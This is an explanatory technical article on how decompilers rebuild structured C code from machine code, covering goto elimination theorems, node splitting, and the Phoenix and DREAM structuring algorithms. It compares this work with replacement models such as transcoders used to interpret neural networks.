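# Decompiled Code That Behaves Like the Program but Is Built Differently, and What It Shows About Replacement Models of Neural Networks

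## Background: how compilation loses structure, and what a replacement model is

A decompiler translates machine code, the instructions a processor executes, back into source code that a person can read. Security analysts use decompilers to study malware and to look for vulnerabilities in software whose source code they do not have. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) traces the idea to Maurice Halstead's D-Neliac decompiler of the 1960s. Common decompilers today, such as Hex-Rays and Ghidra, produce code similar to the programming language C.

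Decompiled code can do exactly what the machine code does and still look nothing like what the programmer wrote. Researchers who study neural networks face a related problem when they use replacement models, which are simplified substitutes for parts of a network. They study the substitute to try to learn how the network works, but a substitute that gives the right outputs may compute them differently from the network.

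### A small function and its machine code

The following C function adds up the positive numbers in a list `a` of length `n`.

```c
int sum_positive(int *a, int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (a[i] > 0)
            total += a[i];
    }
    return total;
}
```

A compiler translates source like this into machine code. For AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set used by most phones, a plain translation looks roughly as follows.

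```
        mov   w2, #0                  ; A
        mov   w3, #0
        b     test
body:   ldr   w4, [x0, w3, sxtw #2]   ; B
        cmp   w4, #0
        b.le  next
        add   w2, w2, w4              ; C
next:   add   w3, w3, #1              ; D
test:   cmp   w3, w1                  ; E
        b.lt  body
        mov   w0, w2                  ; F
        ret
```

Names such as `w2` stand for registers, the processor's built-in storage slots. The instruction `b` always jumps. `b.le` jumps only if the result of the comparison just before it was "less than or equal", and `b.lt` only if it was "less than". The compiler has replaced the `for` and the `if` with comparisons and jumps.

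Compilers and decompilers represent such code as a control-flow graph. Each node is a basic block, a run of instructions that execution enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom. Each arrow is a possible move from one block to another. This function has six blocks, labeled with letters in the listing.

| Block | What it does | Where execution can go next |
|---|---|---|
| A | sets the total and the counter to 0 | E |
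| B | loads a list element and compares it with 0 | C if it is positive, otherwise D |
| C | adds the element to the total | D |
| D | adds 1 to the counter | E |
| E | compares the counter with the length | B if it is smaller, otherwise F |
| F | returns the total | nowhere |

The loop remains in the graph as a cycle from E to B and back through D, and the `if` as a fork at B whose two branches meet again at D.

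The compiled code has lost much of what was in the source. The names `total` and `i` have become `w2` and `w3`. The type declarations are gone, although the load instruction still shows that a list element is four bytes wide and the signed comparisons suggest an `int`. The choice of loop construct is also lost, because a `while` loop with `i++` on its last line could have compiled to the same instructions. The source tests whether the element is positive, while the machine code jumps away when it is not. *DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) shows the same losses in another function. In that function, the source condition `x == 0` became a jump taken when `x` is not zero, and `return finish(y)` became a bare jump that a decompiler must recognise as a function call. The compiler also added instructions to save and restore registers, which correspond to nothing in the source.

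The plain translation keeps the order of actions under each condition. If an element is positive, the addition happens before the counter moves on. An optimising compiler may keep less, because it can reorder, merge or delete steps as long as the change can't be observed from outside the program. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) lists some common optimisations, including inlining, which copies the body of a called function into its caller, and loop unrolling, which writes out several rounds of a loop one after another.

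### From machine code back to C

*Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C* (Basque, Bajaj and colleagues, 2024) describes modern decompilers as generally working in three phases. In the first, the decompiler recovers the control-flow graph by decoding the bytes into instructions, finding where functions start and end, and connecting the blocks. This is difficult because no algorithm can identify exactly which instructions are reachable in every binary.

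In the next step, type inference, the decompiler works out where the variables are stored and guesses their types from how the code uses them. If a function reads an argument register before writing to it, the function probably takes a parameter in that register. But the code doesn't always contain enough clues. Priya and colleagues point out that a 64-bit value may be an integer or a pointer (a memory address), and that when no caller uses a function's result, nothing constrains the function's return type.

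Structuring is the last phase, and the one that matters most here. It turns the graph into `if`, `while`, `switch` and similar constructs. For the example above, a decompiler might find the cycle and the fork and print this:

```c
int f(int *a0, int a1) {
    int v1 = 0;
    int v2 = 0;
    while (v2 < a1) {
        if (a0[v2] > 0)
            v1 += a0[v2];
        v2++;
    }
    return v1;
}
```

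That is a good result, although the `for` has become a `while`. Machine learning has made progress in other parts of decompilation, particularly in guessing names, but hardly any in structuring. Of the 29 studies that Shimane and colleagues assign to this stage, 28 use no learned model as their central mechanism. Explicit algorithms therefore mostly determine the shape of decompiled code, and one can ask why each algorithm produced the shape it did.

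Real graphs are often messier than this one. When no construct fits, most decompilers fall back on `goto`, a C statement that jumps to a labelled line. A decompiler that used nothing else would print the example like this:

```c
int f(int *a0, int a1) {
    int v1 = 0;
    int v2 = 0;
    goto test;
body:
    if (a0[v2] <= 0) goto next;
    v1 += a0[v2];
next:
    v2++;
test:
    if (v2 < a1) goto body;
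    return v1;
}
```

The code is correct and follows the machine code almost line by line, but few programmers would write it. A goto that appears in the decompiled code but not in the source is called a spurious goto. Programmers do write some gotos themselves, and Basque and colleagues count 3,754 in version 6.1 of the Linux kernel. Some decompilers print no gotos at all, but their output has duplicated code or extra conditions instead. Basque and colleagues note that one control-flow graph can generally be structured in many ways that all behave alike, which makes it difficult to choose among them.

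### Same behaviour, different organisation

Two programs are semantically equivalent if they produce the same results and effects on every input. An effect is anything observable from outside the program, such as writing to a file. The three C versions of `sum_positive` are semantically equivalent. They also perform the same steps in the same order, and differ only in how those steps are written.

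Equivalence allows much larger differences than that. Here are two functions that add up the whole numbers from 1 to `n`.

```c
int sum_loop(unsigned char n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++)
        total += i;
    return total;
}

int sum_formula(unsigned char n) {
    return n * (n + 1) / 2;
}
```

An `unsigned char` normally holds a number from 0 to 255, so anyone can check that `sum_loop` and `sum_formula` agree on all 256 inputs. But `sum_loop` performs up to 255 additions to the total, while `sum_formula` always does one addition, one multiplication and one division. The control-flow graph of `sum_loop` contains a cycle, while that of `sum_formula` is a single block. A test that looks only at inputs and outputs can't tell the functions apart, though timing them could.

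A proof of correctness also doesn't determine how the code should look. Priya and colleagues built a decompiler for the output of CompCert, a C compiler that itself has a machine-checked proof, and proved theorems about any input the decompiler accepts. Their argument uses a simulation, a relation between the states of the C program and the states of the assembly program (the readable form of machine code). The two programs start in related states. Whenever the C program takes a step, the assembly program can match it with a sequence of steps that produces the same observable events and ends in a related state. If the C program finishes, the assembly program finishes with the same result. The assembly program therefore reproduces every defined behaviour of the C program.

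Full equivalence also requires that the C program never do anything the C language leaves undefined. For example, dividing an integer by zero returns zero on an AArch64 processor but is undefined in C. A decompiled `x / y` may therefore compile back to the original instruction and still not mean the same thing when `y` is zero.

The code that comes with this guarantee is far from the source. The decompiler prints one labelled statement for each node of an intermediate control-flow graph, joins them with gotos, and recovers no structured loops or `switch` statements. The theorem allows tidier code but does not require it. Across 45,660 functions, the output had 4.11 times as many tokens (the words and symbols of the code) as the original and almost 17 times as many local variable declarations. On a sample of 100 functions, Ghidra's output, which carries no such proof, was closer to the source,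 with a median token distance of 0.691 compared with 0.845 for the proven decompiler's output.

Accepted reconstructions can also have wrong function signatures, which state the types a function takes and returns. When the original signatures were unavailable, the decompiler had to guess them, and among 1,198 accepted reconstructions with comparable records, only 112 had every signature right. Those 1,198 were not a random sample, so the exact rate means little. Whatever the exact rate, wrong guesses can pass because the theorem relates the C code to an assembly program with the guessed signatures already filled in, and a wrong guess can be consistent with itself.

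### Source, binary and decompiled code

"The program" can mean at least three things: the source that the programmer wrote, the optimised binary that runs, and the decompiled code. Suppose a programmer writes `sum_loop` and the compiler replaces the loop with the formula, as some optimising compilers can. The binary then contains no loop, so a decompiler that prints the formula describes the binary correctly but doesn't recover the source. If it prints the loop instead, it recovers the source but describes a computation that the processor never performs.

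The better answer depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who wants to know what the programmer intended would rather have the loop, while someone looking for a mistake that the compiler introduced needs the formula. Shimane and colleagues define decompilation as seeking both to preserve the program's behaviour and to recover source-level structure where possible. An analyst can test behaviour against the binary alone, but researchers need the source to score source structure, so in practice they test decompilers on programs whose source is already available.

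Reproducing the original binary is a stricter standard than matching its behaviour. Abusabha and Hwang describe Decompetition, a system by Burk and colleagues that counts a decompilation as perfect when compiling it yields the same binary, byte for byte. This standard would rule out `sum_formula` as a decompilation of a binary that loops, but it would not distinguish `for` from `while` when both compile to the same bytes.

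### Layers, features and replacement models

A neural network has parameters where a program has instructions. Parameters are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the network's outputs are good. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares studying networks to reverse engineering software. In its table of parallels, the parameters correspond to the binary, the network's architecture to the processor, and its activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input, to the contents of memory. The table has no row for source code, and nobody wrote the network's parameters as a program first.

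The networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token that it updates layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both parts add their results to the running list, known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

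$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer. In its basic form the MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here the $W$s and $b$s are parameters, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is the activation of one neuron.

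Many neurons in an MLP respond to several unrelated things, which makes the MLP harder to interpret. Researchers therefore look for better units, called features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, such as a direction, that predicts the presence of some concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it. In a replacement model, a feature is something more concrete, a unit of the substitute that is active on a recognisable kind of input.

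A transcoder supplies such units. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, introduce it as a wider stand-in for an MLP layer in which few units are active at any one time. It takes the same input $h$ as the MLP and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The entries of $z$ are the features, and training pushes $\hat{y}$ towards the MLP's true output while keeping most of $z$ at zero. A researcher can then list the few active features and see what each adds to the output. A cross-layer transcoder has the same encoding step, but its features can also contribute to the reconstructed outputs of later layers, according to the paper on *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training these models.

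Replacing the MLPs throughout a network with transcoders, while keeping its attention layers, gives a replacement model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using a cross-layer transcoder on an 18-layer language model. Their largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which included only cases that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. They could also make the outputs match exactly on a single prompt by adding correction terms. But they warn that the replacement "may use different mechanisms from the underlying model", and the exact match does not rule this out, because the correction terms guarantee a match whatever the mechanism.

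A replacement can match a network in more than one sense. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how well a substitute reproduces a layer's output, and separately how much the whole model's predictions change when the substitute takes the layer's place. On Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, keeping only a layer's most active neurons and adding a small trained correction reproduced the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did, but changed the final predictions less. They also compared the replacement's features with the original neurons. In late layers, more than half of all feature activations came from features that closely track a single original neuron, so much of the replacement's activity there corresponds to something in the network. The remaining features varied more from one training run to the next.

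Decompiled code matches its original more strongly than a replacement model does. Equivalence between programs covers every input and is sometimes proved, but it doesn't show whether the original program loops or applies a formula. A replacement model matches the original network only approximately and on a sample of prompts. However, it is trained to approximate the original's output at every MLP layer, which leaves it less freedom than matching only the final answer would. How much less is not obvious, particularly when features can write across layers. In both cases, someone with a readable copy that behaves like the original has to decide what that behaviour reveals about how the original is organised inside.

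## Rewriting any flowchart without goto: the theorems of 1966 to 2008

In the 1960s and 1970s programmers argued about whether anyone should use `goto`. A ban makes sense only if every program can be written without it. Böhm and Jacopini (1966) proved this is possible in *Flow Diagrams, Turing Machines, and Languages with only Two Formation Rules*. They showed that every flowchart (an older name for a control-flow graph) has a semantically equivalent program that uses only sequences of statements, `if` and `while`.

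A decompiler's structuring step also rewrites a flowchart as structured code. The theorem guarantees that it can always do this without a goto, but not what the resulting code will look like.

### One loop and one variable

The best-known proof uses a single loop and one extra variable. It is often credited to Böhm and Jacopini, but Ramshaw notes in *Eliminating go to's while Preserving Program Structure* (1988) that this is somewhat inaccurate. In the following example program, `p` and `q` are tests, and `B`, `C` and `D` are any actions.

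```c
      if (p()) goto at_C;
at_B: B();
at_C: C();
      if (q()) goto at_B;
      D();
```

`B` and `C` form a loop that execution can enter at either one, depending on `p`. A `while` loop has only one entry point, so this loop can't be translated directly into one. The construction avoids the problem by numbering the steps and storing the number of the next step in a variable.

```c
int next = 1;
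while (next != 0) {
    if (next == 1)      { if (p()) next = 3; else next = 2; }
    else if (next == 2) { B(); next = 3; }
    else if (next == 3) { C(); if (q()) next = 2; else next = 4; }
    else                { D(); next = 0; }
}
```

This preserves behaviour because, at the start of each round, `next` holds the number of the step that the original program would perform at that point. The round performs that step and stores the number of its successor, so the same holds at the start of the following round. A processor similarly keeps the address of the next instruction in a register called the program counter. In *The Translation of 'Go To' Programs to 'While' Programs*, Ashcroft and Manna (1971) describe the loop as simply interpreting the original program.

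However, the original program's organisation is lost. Every program becomes one loop around a list of numbered cases, whether it had three nested loops or none, and the flowchart's arrows become numbers assigned to `next`. In the new program's control-flow graph, every case leads back to the top of the loop and from there to any other case, so the graph has a path from `B` straight to `D` that execution never takes. Ashcroft and Manna point out that if a `while` program is turned into a flowchart and then back by this method, the result "will not resemble the original".

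The construction above, which could be called a dispatch loop, loses the original's structure but performs the same actions in the same order. This keeps it much closer to its original than `sum_formula` is to `sum_loop`. Zhang, Kappé and colleagues (2024), in *CF-GKAT*, call two programs trace equivalent when their actions always match in this way. They built a tool that checks trace equivalence automatically and efficiently. It confirms, for example, that a small program written with gotos matches both a version with `break` and a dispatch loop. They also used it to check the structuring done by Ghidra. Their definition leaves variables like `next` out of the trace because such variables affect only control flow. That is reasonable for checking correctness, but a person reading the code still has to follow `next` to work out the order of the actions.

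A variable that records less can do less damage. In the example, it only needs to record whether the first round should skip `B`.

```c
int skip = p();
do {
    if (!skip) B();
    skip = 0;
    C();
} while (q());
D();
```

Ashcroft and Manna gave a general method for rewriting flowcharts without goto. It adds true-or-false variables only where the flowchart needs them and leaves existing `while` loops unchanged. A later algorithm by Erosa and Hendren moves gotos one at a time. To move a goto into a loop, it sets a flag, skips the code before the loop, forces the loop to start, and jumps to the right place inside. *CF-GKAT* (Van Koevering, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that this step is correct.

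### Copying code instead

The example also has a rewrite with no extra variable, in which `B` appears twice.

```c
if (!p()) B();
while (1) {
    C();
    if (!q()) break;
    B();
}
D();
```

Execution now enters the loop only at `C`. If `p` is false, the program runs a separate copy of `B` before the loop starts. The table traces the original, the dispatch loop and the copied version when `p` is false and `q` is true on the first test and false on the second.

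| Original program | Value of `next` in the dispatch loop | Position in the copied version |
|---|---|---|
| tests `p`: false | 1 | opening `if` |
| does `B` | 2 | copy of `B` before the loop |
| does `C` | 3 | inside the loop |
| tests `q`: true | 3 | inside the loop |
| does `B` | 2 | copy of `B` inside the loop |
| does `C` | 3 | inside the loop |
| tests `q`: false | 3 | inside the loop |
| does `D` | 4 | after the loop |

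If `p` is true instead, the first `B` drops out of all three versions and the rest stays the same.

Peterson, Kasami and Tokura (1973) proved in *On the Capabilities of While, Repeat, and Exit Statements* that a loop of this shape cannot be rewritten without adding a variable or copying code. They allowed `if`, endless loops, and multi-level exits, which are like `break` but can leave several nested loops at once. Any loop built from these statements corresponds to a part of the flowchart that contains a cycle and has a single entry. The flowchart here has no such part, so any rewrite must either lengthen the program or change the sequence of steps.

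### Reducible graphs and node splitting

Compiler writers call a control-flow graph reducible if execution can enter each of its loops at only one place. An equivalent definition gives a mechanical test, which consists of shrinking the graph with two operations:

- T1 removes an arrow from a node to itself.
- T2 merges a node into its predecessor, provided it has exactly one.

The graph is reducible if these operations can shrink it to a single node. The graph of `sum_positive` is reducible. Its loop body merges into the loop test, which leaves an arrow from that node to itself. T1 removes this arrow, and the remaining nodes then merge into one.

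The example with two entries cannot be reduced this way. Its four nodes are `B`, `D`, the test of `p`, and `C` combined with the test of `q`. T2 merges `D` into `C`. The test of `p` then leads to both `B` and `C`, which also lead to each other, so each has two predecessors and neither operation applies.

Node splitting allows the reduction to continue. *Handling Irreducible Loops*, by Unger and Mueller, describes it as a third operation, which takes a node with several predecessors and gives each predecessor its own copy. Splitting `B` produces one copy after the test of `p` and another after `C`. Each copy has a single predecessor, so T2 merges it into that predecessor. This leaves an arrow from `C` to itself, which T1 removes, and the graph shrinks to one node. Undoing the merges while keeping the copies gives the graph of the copied version above.

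Peterson and colleagues proved that node splitting works on every flowchart. Their procedure picks the largest region that contains a loop with several entries and copies nodes so that the loop has only one entry. The copies can contain new loops with several entries, but only in smaller regions, so the procedure eventually ends.

Most programs that people write have reducible graphs. But Unger and Mueller note that some compiler optimisations create irreducible loops, so a decompiler can encounter one even if the programmer never wrote a goto. It can then choose which code to copy. In the example, it could have copied `C` and its test instead of `B`. Unger and Mueller look for the choice that adds the least code, and they show that always copying the smallest piece first doesn't necessarily find it. Minimising size is sensible for a compiler, but a smaller result isn't necessarily closer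 to what the programmer wrote.

### How much copying it can take

Each split can create further nodes that need splitting, and compiler textbooks had long warned that the code could grow exponentially. Carter, Ferrante and Thomborson proved in *Folklore Confirmed* (2003) that for some graphs this growth is unavoidable however the nodes are copied.

Their example is the complete graph on $n$ nodes, in which any step can follow any step, including itself. If each node has its own label, the paths from the starting node produce every sequence of labels that begins with the starting label. An equivalent graph must produce exactly the same sequences, though several of its nodes may share a label. Carter and colleagues show that a reducible equivalent needs at least $2^{n-1}$ nodes.

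The proof looks at how T1 and T2 shrink the reducible graph. The last merge joins two regions, and because the graph is reducible, each region has a single entry node. Call the regions $L$ and $R$, and let $l$ be the label on the entry of $L$. Some sequences force execution into $R$, since otherwise $R$ would be superfluous. Once there, execution can get back to $L$ only through a node labelled $l$. If the rest of the sequence never contains $l$, then $R$ has to handle it alone, and so $R$ must be able to spell out every sequence of the other $n-1$ labels. By the same reasoning, $L$ must handle every sequence that avoids the entry label of $R$. If $S_n$ is the smallest number of nodes that can handle all sequences of $n$ labels, then

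$$S_1 = 1, \qquad S_n \ge 2\,S_{n-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S_n \ge 2^{n-1}.$$

The bound is 512 nodes for $n = 10$ and 524,288 for $n = 20$. The result also holds when each node has at most two outgoing arrows, which matters because real branch instructions usually choose between two destinations. Carter and colleagues show this by replacing each node that has more arrows with a small tree of two-way branches. For $n = 10$, this turns 10 nodes into 90, and the reducible version still needs at least 512.

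Ordinary programs look nothing like a complete graph. Carter and colleagues came to the problem through obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of code to make it hard to analyse, where a worst case is useful. Their bound also applies only to rewrites without added variables. A dispatch loop, which adds a variable, needs only ten cases for the ten-node graph. A decompiler may therefore have to either duplicate a huge amount of code in a badly tangled function or add a variable that the programmer never declared.

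### When an extra variable is unavoidable

Copying removed the need for a variable in the two-entry loop, but it can't always do so. *The Böhm–Jacopini Theorem Is False, Propositionally* (Kozen and Tseng, 2008) shows that some flowcharts have no equivalent built from `if` and `while` alone. "Propositionally" means that tests and actions are treated as symbols about which nothing is known but their names, so there are no variables to add. Ashcroft and Manna, and later Kosaraju, had already shown that extra variables are sometimes unavoidable. Kozen and Tseng recast these results in terms of automata, with simpler and more rigorous proofs.

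Zhang and colleagues give a short program of this kind. In C it looks like this, where `X` and `Y` are actions that may change the outcome of `t`:

```c
while (t()) {
    X();
    if (t()) break;
    Y();
}
```

The program must continue after `X` if `t` is false, but after `Y` if `t` is true. The decision therefore depends on which action has just run, and the original program keeps that information in its position in the code. A plain `while` loop always makes its decision at the same place, using only `t`. Adding copies of the body doesn't solve this, because they cover only a fixed number of rounds and the loop can run for any number.

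Ashcroft and Manna also proved that for some flowcharts, no `while` program restricted to the same variable, tests and operations always produces the same final result, even by a different sequence of steps. Their example is a flowchart that reads a string one letter at a time and deletes each letter as it goes. Each letter determines which of two operations the program must perform one step later, when the letter is already gone. With `if` and `while` alone, some rewrites therefore have to add state that the original did not keep in a variable.

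Kozen and Tseng note that multi-level exits remove this need. C doesn't have them. Its `break` leaves only the innermost loop or `switch`, and Peterson and colleagues showed that single-level exits are not always enough, even with copying. This is one reason C programmers sometimes use a goto to leave nested loops.

Ramshaw sets out how the answer changes with what the rewrite has to preserve.

| What must stay the same | What the rewrite may add | When it can remove every goto |
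|---|---|---|
| Final outputs | Variables | Always, using one `while` and some `if`s |
| Order of tests and actions | Copies of code | Always, using multi-level exits |
| Control-flow graph | Endless loops and multi-level exits | Only if the graph is reducible |
| Control-flow graph and the rest of the program text | Endless loops and multi-level exits | Only if the graph is still reducible after adding arrows for the order of the text |

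The last row is Ramshaw's contribution, which came out of a project to translate the typesetting program TeX from one programming language to another. Ramshaw could insist on preserving the text because the source was available. A decompiler has only the graph, so it can't check whether it has preserved the text.

### Four devices and what they add

When the usual constructs don't fit, a structuring algorithm has four options: gotos, copied code, copied conditions and structural variables. A structural variable only records where execution should go next, like `next` and `skip` above. The algorithm can face this choice even in code without a loop. Here is one such fragment written in all four ways.

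```c
/* goto */
if (x) { A(); if (y) goto end; } else B();
C();
end: D();

/* copied code */
if (x) { A(); if (!y) C(); } else { B(); C(); }
D();

/* copied condition */
if (x) A(); else B();
if (!x || !y) C();
D();

/* structural variable */
int skip = 0;
if (x) { A(); skip = y; } else B();
if (!skip) C();
D();
```

The goto adds a label and a jump. It duplicates no code and needs no extra tests, but the reader has to find the label to see what the jump skips.

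Copying code adds a second call to `C`. A reader may think the programmer chose to write that call separately, and an analyst who finds a bug in one copy has to notice the other. The decompiler rev.ng relies on copying. Peterson and colleagues suggest moving a long copied piece into a function and calling it twice, but then the output contains a function that may not have existed in the source.

The copied condition tests `x` a second time. Execution reaches `C` exactly when `!x || !y` is true. This is called the reaching condition of `C`, and the decompiler DREAM builds its output around such conditions. The rewrite is correct only if `A` and `B` leave `x` unchanged. Otherwise the decompiler must first save the old value of `x`, which adds a variable after all. Repeated tests must also have no side effects.

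The structural variable adds state. It looks like any other variable in the decompiled code, so a reader may spend time working out what it represents, although it only records a position in the code.

The source may have contained none of these. Suppose the programmer wrote a helper function and called it just before `D()`:

```c
void prepare(void) {
    if (x) { A(); if (y) return; } else B();
    C();
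}
```

If the compiler copies the body of `prepare` into its caller, the `return` becomes a jump past `C`, and the control-flow graph is the same as that of the fragment above. The programmer wrote no goto, called `C` once, tested `x` once and declared no flag. All four versions behave correctly, but a decompiler would have to work out that part of the code was once a separate function to recover what the programmer wrote.

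## From pattern matching to goto-free decompilers, 1980 to 2020

For decades, most decompilers printed a goto whenever the usual constructs didn't fit. Researchers then built two decompilers that never print one. DREAM (2015) copies conditions to avoid it, and rev.ng's decompiler (2020) mainly copies code. Both are designed to produce code that is easy to read, which may differ from the code the programmer wrote.

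### Matching known shapes

Sharir published structural analysis in 1980 to speed up data-flow analysis, in which a compiler works out how values move through a program. Decompiler writers later adopted it for structuring, and many of the decompilers that print gotos are based on it.

The algorithm has a list of shapes, one for each construct. For example, an `if` with an `else` is a fork whose two branches meet again. The algorithm visits the nodes of the graph, roughly from the end of the function to its start, and compares the area around each node with the shapes on the list. When a shape matches, the algorithm collapses the matching nodes into one and records which construct they formed. It repeats this until only one node is left.

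The graph of `sum_positive` from the background section collapses in four steps:

1. Block B tests the element, and C runs only if the element is positive. Together they form an `if`.
2. This `if` always continues to D, so the two form a sequence.
3. E tests the counter, runs that sequence and comes back to E, which is the shape of a `while` loop.
4. A, the loop and F form a sequence.

The recorded steps form the structured program, which has a `while` around an `if`. T1 and T2, the operations that test whether a graph is reducible, shrink it in a similar way but don't record any constructs.

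The next example doesn't collapse. Here `x` and `y` are variables, and `A` to `D` are any actions.

```c
if (x) {
    if (y) { B(); goto end; }
} else {
    A();
}
C();
end:
D();
```

The test of `y` leads to either `B` or `C`, and both lead to `D`. That would be an `if` with an `else`, except that execution can also enter `C` from `A`. The test of `x` doesn't fit a pattern either, because one path from it goes through `B` and bypasses `C`. Plain structural analysis finds no matching pattern, so it prints at least one goto.

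*Native x86 Decompilation Using Semantics-Preserving Structural Analysis and Iterative Control-Flow Structuring* (Schwartz, Lee and colleagues, 2013) traces modern decompilers back to dcc, which Cifuentes built for a 1994 thesis. dcc translated DOS programs into C using interval analysis, the predecessor of structural analysis. Cifuentes added four patterns for compound conditions such as `x || y`, which a compiler splits into several jumps. When dcc reached code it couldn't handle, it printed assembly. Cifuentes judged the output by how much shorter it was than the assembly, and did not measure whether it was correct.

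Later researchers extended the list of shapes. In 2011, for example, Engel and colleagues added shapes for `break` and `continue`. A longer list covers more graphs, but some graphs will always match none of its shapes.

### Phoenix: correct patterns and fewer gotos

Schwartz and colleagues found that common versions of structural analysis could change what a program does. The error came from the pattern for loops with more than one exit, such as this one:

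```c
while (1) {
    if (x == 1) { P(); break; }
    if (y == 2) { Q(); break; }
    W();
}
R();
```

The older algorithms collapse the loop into one node with two exits, one for `x == 1` and one for `y == 2`. The result looks like an `if` with an `else`, since one exit leads to `P`, the other to `Q`, and both then lead to `R`. If `x` is 1 and `y` is 2, the original program runs `P` because it tests `x` first. But the collapsed node loses the order of the tests and allows either exit, so the decompiled code may run `Q` instead. Data-flow analysis depends only on which nodes can follow which, so losing the order does no harm there, but in a decompiler it produces wrong code.

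Their decompiler, Phoenix, prevents this by collapsing such a loop only after replacing every exit with a `break`, a `continue` or a goto. Phoenix checks the conditions on the arrows as well as the shape of the graph. A fork counts as an `if` with an `else` only if its two conditions are opposites, so Phoenix doesn't treat a `switch` with cases 2 and 3 as one.

To test the change, Schwartz and colleagues decompiled 107 programs from GNU coreutils, a collection of standard Linux tools such as `mkdir` and `mv`. In each program they replaced as many functions as possible with decompiled versions, recompiled it and ran the coreutils tests. When Phoenix used the corrected patterns, 60 programs passed all their tests, compared with 46 when it used the older ones. Schwartz and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to type inference. With Hex-Rays, 28 programs passed, but its developers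 don't intend its output to be recompiled, and Schwartz and colleagues had to convert it to standard C first.

Phoenix also reduces the number of gotos. When no pattern matches, it removes one arrow from the graph, prints a goto in its place and tries the patterns again on what is left. The removed arrow no longer prevents the algorithm from structuring the code around it. Schwartz and colleagues call this iterative refinement. On 8,676 functions, Phoenix printed 40 gotos with iterative refinement and 1,229 without it.

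Decompilers choose which arrow to turn into a goto mainly by the shape of the graph. When Phoenix does this as a last resort, for example, it prefers an arrow between two nodes when execution can reach each without passing through the other. Such a rule can't show which jump, if any, the programmer wrote as a goto.

Another change did bring the output closer to the source. A loop often contains a few statements just before a `break`. Execution never returns from those statements to the top of the loop, so the standard definition of a loop excludes them, and the decompiler needs gotos to reach them. Phoenix counts them as part of the loop, which restores the `break`. Without this change, it would have printed 73 gotos instead of 40.

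### Asking when each block runs

Gotos remained common in practice. *No More Gotos* (Yakdan, Eschweiler and colleagues, 2015) reports that Hex-Rays printed 1,571 of them in 49,514 lines of code for one sample of the Zeus malware, or about one every 32 lines. The paper presents DREAM, which it describes as the first decompiler to print no gotos. DREAM works out the condition under which each block runs and builds the code from those conditions, without using a list of shapes.

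The basic method applies to a region without loops that has one entry and one place where execution continues afterwards. For each node $n$, DREAM computes the reaching condition $c_r(n_s, n)$, which is true exactly when execution that starts at the entry $n_s$ arrives at $n$:

$$c_r(n_s, n) = \bigvee_{v \in \mathrm{Preds}(n)} \big( c_r(n_s, v) \wedge \tau(v, n) \big)$$

$\mathrm{Preds}(n)$ is the set of nodes with an arrow to $n$, and $\tau(v, n)$ is the condition on the arrow from $v$ to $n$. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\bigvee$ joins the terms with "or". Execution reaches $n$ if it reaches some predecessor and then takes the arrow from there to $n$. The reaching condition of the entry is "true". DREAM handles every node after its predecessors, so it has already computed the conditions it needs.

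For the example that structural analysis couldn't collapse, the formula gives these results:

| Node | How execution gets there | Reaching condition |
|---|---|---|
| `A` | from the test of `x`, if false | `!x` |
| Test of `y` | from the test of `x`, if true | `x` |
| `B` | from the test of `y`, if true | `x && y` |
| `C` | from `A`, or from the test of `y` if false | `!x \|\| (x && !y)`, which simplifies to `!x \|\| !y` |
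| `D` | from `B` or from `C` | always true |

DREAM then writes the blocks one after another, each guarded by its condition. The order must follow the arrows, so `A` comes before `C`, and `D` comes last.

```c
if (!x) A();
if (x && y) B();
if (!x || !y) C();
D();
```

This code is already correct and contains no goto. Any region without loops can take this form, so DREAM needs no patterns here. But a long list of guarded blocks is tedious to read, so DREAM refines it in three ways.

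**Opposite or shared conditions.** If the conditions of two blocks are opposites, DREAM joins the blocks into an `if` with an `else`. In the example, `x && y` is the opposite of `!x || !y`:

```c
if (!x) A();
if (x && y) B(); else C();
D();
```

If the conditions for several blocks share a part, as in `x && y` and `x && z`, DREAM can put the blocks inside one `if (x)`, where only `y` and `z` still need testing. Repeating this produces nested `if`s.

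If the remaining conditions compare one variable with constants, DREAM builds a `switch`. Suppose `P` runs when `v` is 1, `Q` when `v` is 1 or 2, and `R` when `v` is 3. `Q` also runs whenever `P` does, so the case for `P` must continue into the case for `Q` without a `break`.

```c
switch (v) {
case 1: P();
case 2: Q(); break;
case 3: R(); break;
}
```

DREAM also looks for groups of blocks where no block has a path to another and the conditions together cover every possibility. Exactly one block in such a group runs each time, so DREAM can write the group as a chain of `if`, `else if` and `else`. The last block needs no condition, because the `else` implies it. DREAM puts the simplest conditions first to make the chain easier to read, so the branches may not be in the programmer's original order.

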